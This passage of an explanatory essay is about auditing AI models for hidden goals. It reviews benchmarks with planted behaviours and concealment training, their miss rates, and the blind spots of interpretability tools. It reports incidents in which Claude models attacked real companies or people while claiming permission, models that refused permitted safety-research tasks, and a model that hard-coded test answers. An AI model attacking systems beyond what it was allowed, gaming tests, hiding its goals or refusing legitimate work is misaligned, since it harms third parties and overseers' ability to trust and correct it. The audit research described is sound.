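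To measure a miss rate, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they usually train that behaviour into the models. In an auditing game, investigators try to find the behaviour without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a miss rate. The result is compatible with a true miss rate of 5% or 70%.

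Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to train each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if at least one guess was correct.

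The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest group of models to audit. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest group but made results slightly worse on the hardest.

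The best tool therefore missed 42% of the behaviours, and the average miss rate on the hardest group was about 78%. In the coin example, those rates would leave probabilities of 53% and 67%. These figures are only illustrations, because the investigator did not use full circuit descriptions and is well behind the best models of late 2026. Also, some of the 14 behaviours, such as getting more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals.

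The benchmark contains no clean models, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. An investigator that has to make ten guesses will presumably flag something in a clean model too. If it raised an alarm for 58% of clean models and 58% of the others, its alarms wouldn't help distinguish between them.

In some of the misses, a tool had found relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the tests' answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another tool, which altered the models' activity to make them more honest, led them to confess to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

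In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much internal tools help when a model's own explanations can't be trusted. They trained 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car or violate a safety policy. Each rule used between one and four of ten facts about the case. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to describe a false rule, and some to give no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, in most conditions with extra information about them, and predicted the other 90. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

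| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affects the decision, was the best of the internal tools. Circuit tracing, the tool closest to a circuit description, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason when they analysed the scores that several of the tools gave to each fact. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% in the sparse-autoencoder and layer-reading scores they analysed. Those scores mostly reflected which facts the model had read, whether or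 not it used them.

They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the observed decisions, the model's explanation and the new case already reveal. A tool that only repeats what an auditor could read in the transcript has an I of zero.

The third benchmark uses behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues investigated odd behaviours by editing prompts, then asked another AI agent to predict the results of the edits. The agent read the original transcript and judged whether, for instance, renaming two numbers in a program would stop a model from making a mistake about the program. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less.

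Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions in tests on two models with agents from three developers. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims drawn from such tools are only suggestive. They also note that most of the behaviours they tested were simpler than those auditors worry about, and that the agents were not allowed to intervene on the model.

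### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

A miss rate measured on planted behaviours may not apply to a goal that a model acquired by accident. Even within *AuditBench*, the rate depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate was 51.3% with models that learned from documents describing the behaviour and then had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% with models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

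Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones for two reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural goal may be more spread out. A planted behaviour can also stand out because it activates concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, a feature of the prompt usually caused the behaviour, so no active concept looked out of place.

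Planted goals may also be harder to find. Researchers train many of these models not to confess, and the training can damage them in ways that interfere with the tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of the *Pando* models kept about 86% of the original model's conversation score and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The researchers retrained models on the same rules by a gentler method. A tool that reads provisional words from the model's middle layers improved most at revealing the rule where general abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the damage had hidden the rule.

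The auditor therefore can't just adjust a published miss rate up or down, but she can measure her own. She can plant goals in copies of the model she is auditing, mix them with clean copies, and ask the analyst to examine them all without knowing which are which. If the analyst found the goal in 10 of 20 copies with planted goals, the true miss rate would probably lie between 30% and 70%, which would put the probability in the coin example between 44% and 65%. The goals would still be planted, but the test would use the same model and analyst as the audit.

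### Anthropic's verdict on its own models

Anthropic reached a verdict on real models when it assessed its cybersecurity incidents. In July the company attributed the incidents to an honest mistake, but in September it changed its explanation to biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively) and recklessness. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

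The evidence came from the models' written reasoning, their answers to questions inserted into the transcripts, replays of edited transcripts, and tools that read internal activity. Anthropic trusts the first two kinds most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable, since the July verdict went wrong by relying on what the models said they believed, and the replays provided some of the best reasons for changing it.

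The models failed in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 dismissed signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and said so in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it. A notice that access was forbidden lowered the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction lowered it to zero. The model's actions therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, and it almost never checked whether it did.

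A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. A single run can therefore mislead an auditor, whether its outcome is good or bad.

Even if the model had no goals beyond the assigned task, it may have had a proxy goal. It might have learned to complete its task by any available means, when its trainers wanted it to stay within certain limits. The two goals agree whenever a task has a permitted solution. In a relevant test, Anthropic told the internal model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where its target went offline, the model always quit within four turns. This is some evidence against the proxy goal, although the model may have counted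 a permitted exit as completing the task. It is not evidence about Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most.

Anthropic found no single root cause. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning for 234 actions. Anthropic's internal tools suggested that the model registered the environment as real in 44 of them, but the company treats this as weak evidence. AI graders produced many of the reported rates, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic's audits before release had missed misalignment this severe.

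In September, Anthropic reported that an unambiguous statement that the target was real always stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. That result evidently does not hold in every situation, which complicates the verdict. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes a review of a separate incident by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic, published on October 23. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When replayed from one point in the incident's transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

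### An investigation that found no sabotage

Anthropic looked for the cause of a known harm, whereas AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* had no incident to explain. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would secretly sabotage research meant to make future models safer. The institute gave the models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found no case of sabotage.

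As with a clean circuit description, the value of this result depends on what the method could have missed. AISI made its simulation realistic enough that the models couldn't reliably tell ordinary work inside it from real work, but when asked, they could still tell the safety tests from ordinary use. AISI also warns that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Too few runs could also miss rare behaviour.

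In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), two of the models often refused the work openly, citing concerns about the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training. Both refused safety-related tasks much more often than general research tasks. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it secretly, so an auditor should count refusals separately. The refusals are also a systematic error if the standard is "do the assigned research". They could come from a cautious rule about certain topics or from a goal of influencing how future models turn out, and the reasons the models gave aren't enough to tell which.

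### What the two mistakes cost

A probability does not tell a developer what to do. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs F, for example in retraining and delay, and ignoring a real goal costs M. If acting would prevent the harm, the developer should act when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means when the probability p of a different goal is above F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, and the choice between 57% and 12% in the coin example decides the matter. If missing the goal is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%, and the developer should act in either case. The second threshold, or a lower one, seems more suitable for an agent that can damage other people's systems, since a delay ends and some damage can't be undone.

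False alarms also do harm, though. If a developer screened 400 models using only the circuit descriptions from the example, and 20 of the models had a different goal, the descriptions would raise an alarm for 10 of those 20 and for 19 of the 380 clean models. About two alarms in three would be false. A developer who retrained after every alarm would waste a lot of work and might start ignoring the alarms. A better response to a first alarm is usually another test, perhaps with restrictions on the model in the meantime.

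Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it trained Mythos 5. It had early versions of some training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it had no legitimate way to succeed, but weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic chose a version trained without them because staff found it much more usable, and although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

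### What to put in the report

A report should let a reader check the verdict or reach a different one. The entries in this table describe an invented audit of a coin agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard of error | The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin wherever it lies. Any other outcome counts as an error. |
| Inputs tested | 100 levels with the coin moved, each run 20 times, and 40 levels with dead ends. Enemies and artwork as in training. No levels with two exits. |
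| Goals tested | Coin: reached in 10% of runs. End of level: reached in 90%. Wall: rejected, because the agent went through it when it could. |
| Circuit description | Drawn from training levels and scored against the agent's own moves. |
| Size of the remainder | The description predicts the wrong move in 3% of steps on levels with a moved coin. |
| Structure of the remainder | Nine in ten of those steps come just as the agent passes the coin. |
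| Reliability of the method | The analyst found 10 of 20 planted goals and raised one false alarm in 20 clean copies. |
| Verdict | A different goal is likely. Undetermined whether it is "reach the end" or "get as far right as possible". |

The remainder has two entries because a 3% error rate looks minor by itself, but errors that cluster around the coin fail the test for noise.

As Karvonen and colleagues suggest, a report on a language model should also separate evidence that anyone can read in the transcript from evidence found only with the internal tools. Otherwise a reader may count the same evidence twice, once from the model's words and again from a tool whose output repeats them.

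"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the remaining explanations predict the same result in every test the auditor could run, or when reasonable assumptions lead to very different probabilities. An auditor who didn't know whether her miss rate was closer to 5% or 50% would have to report a probability range of 12% to 57%. She should name the remaining explanations and the test that would best distinguish them. For the coin agent, that test might be a level with the exit to the left. The developer can still act on an undetermined verdict. If missing a learned goal would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, and the whole range lies above it.
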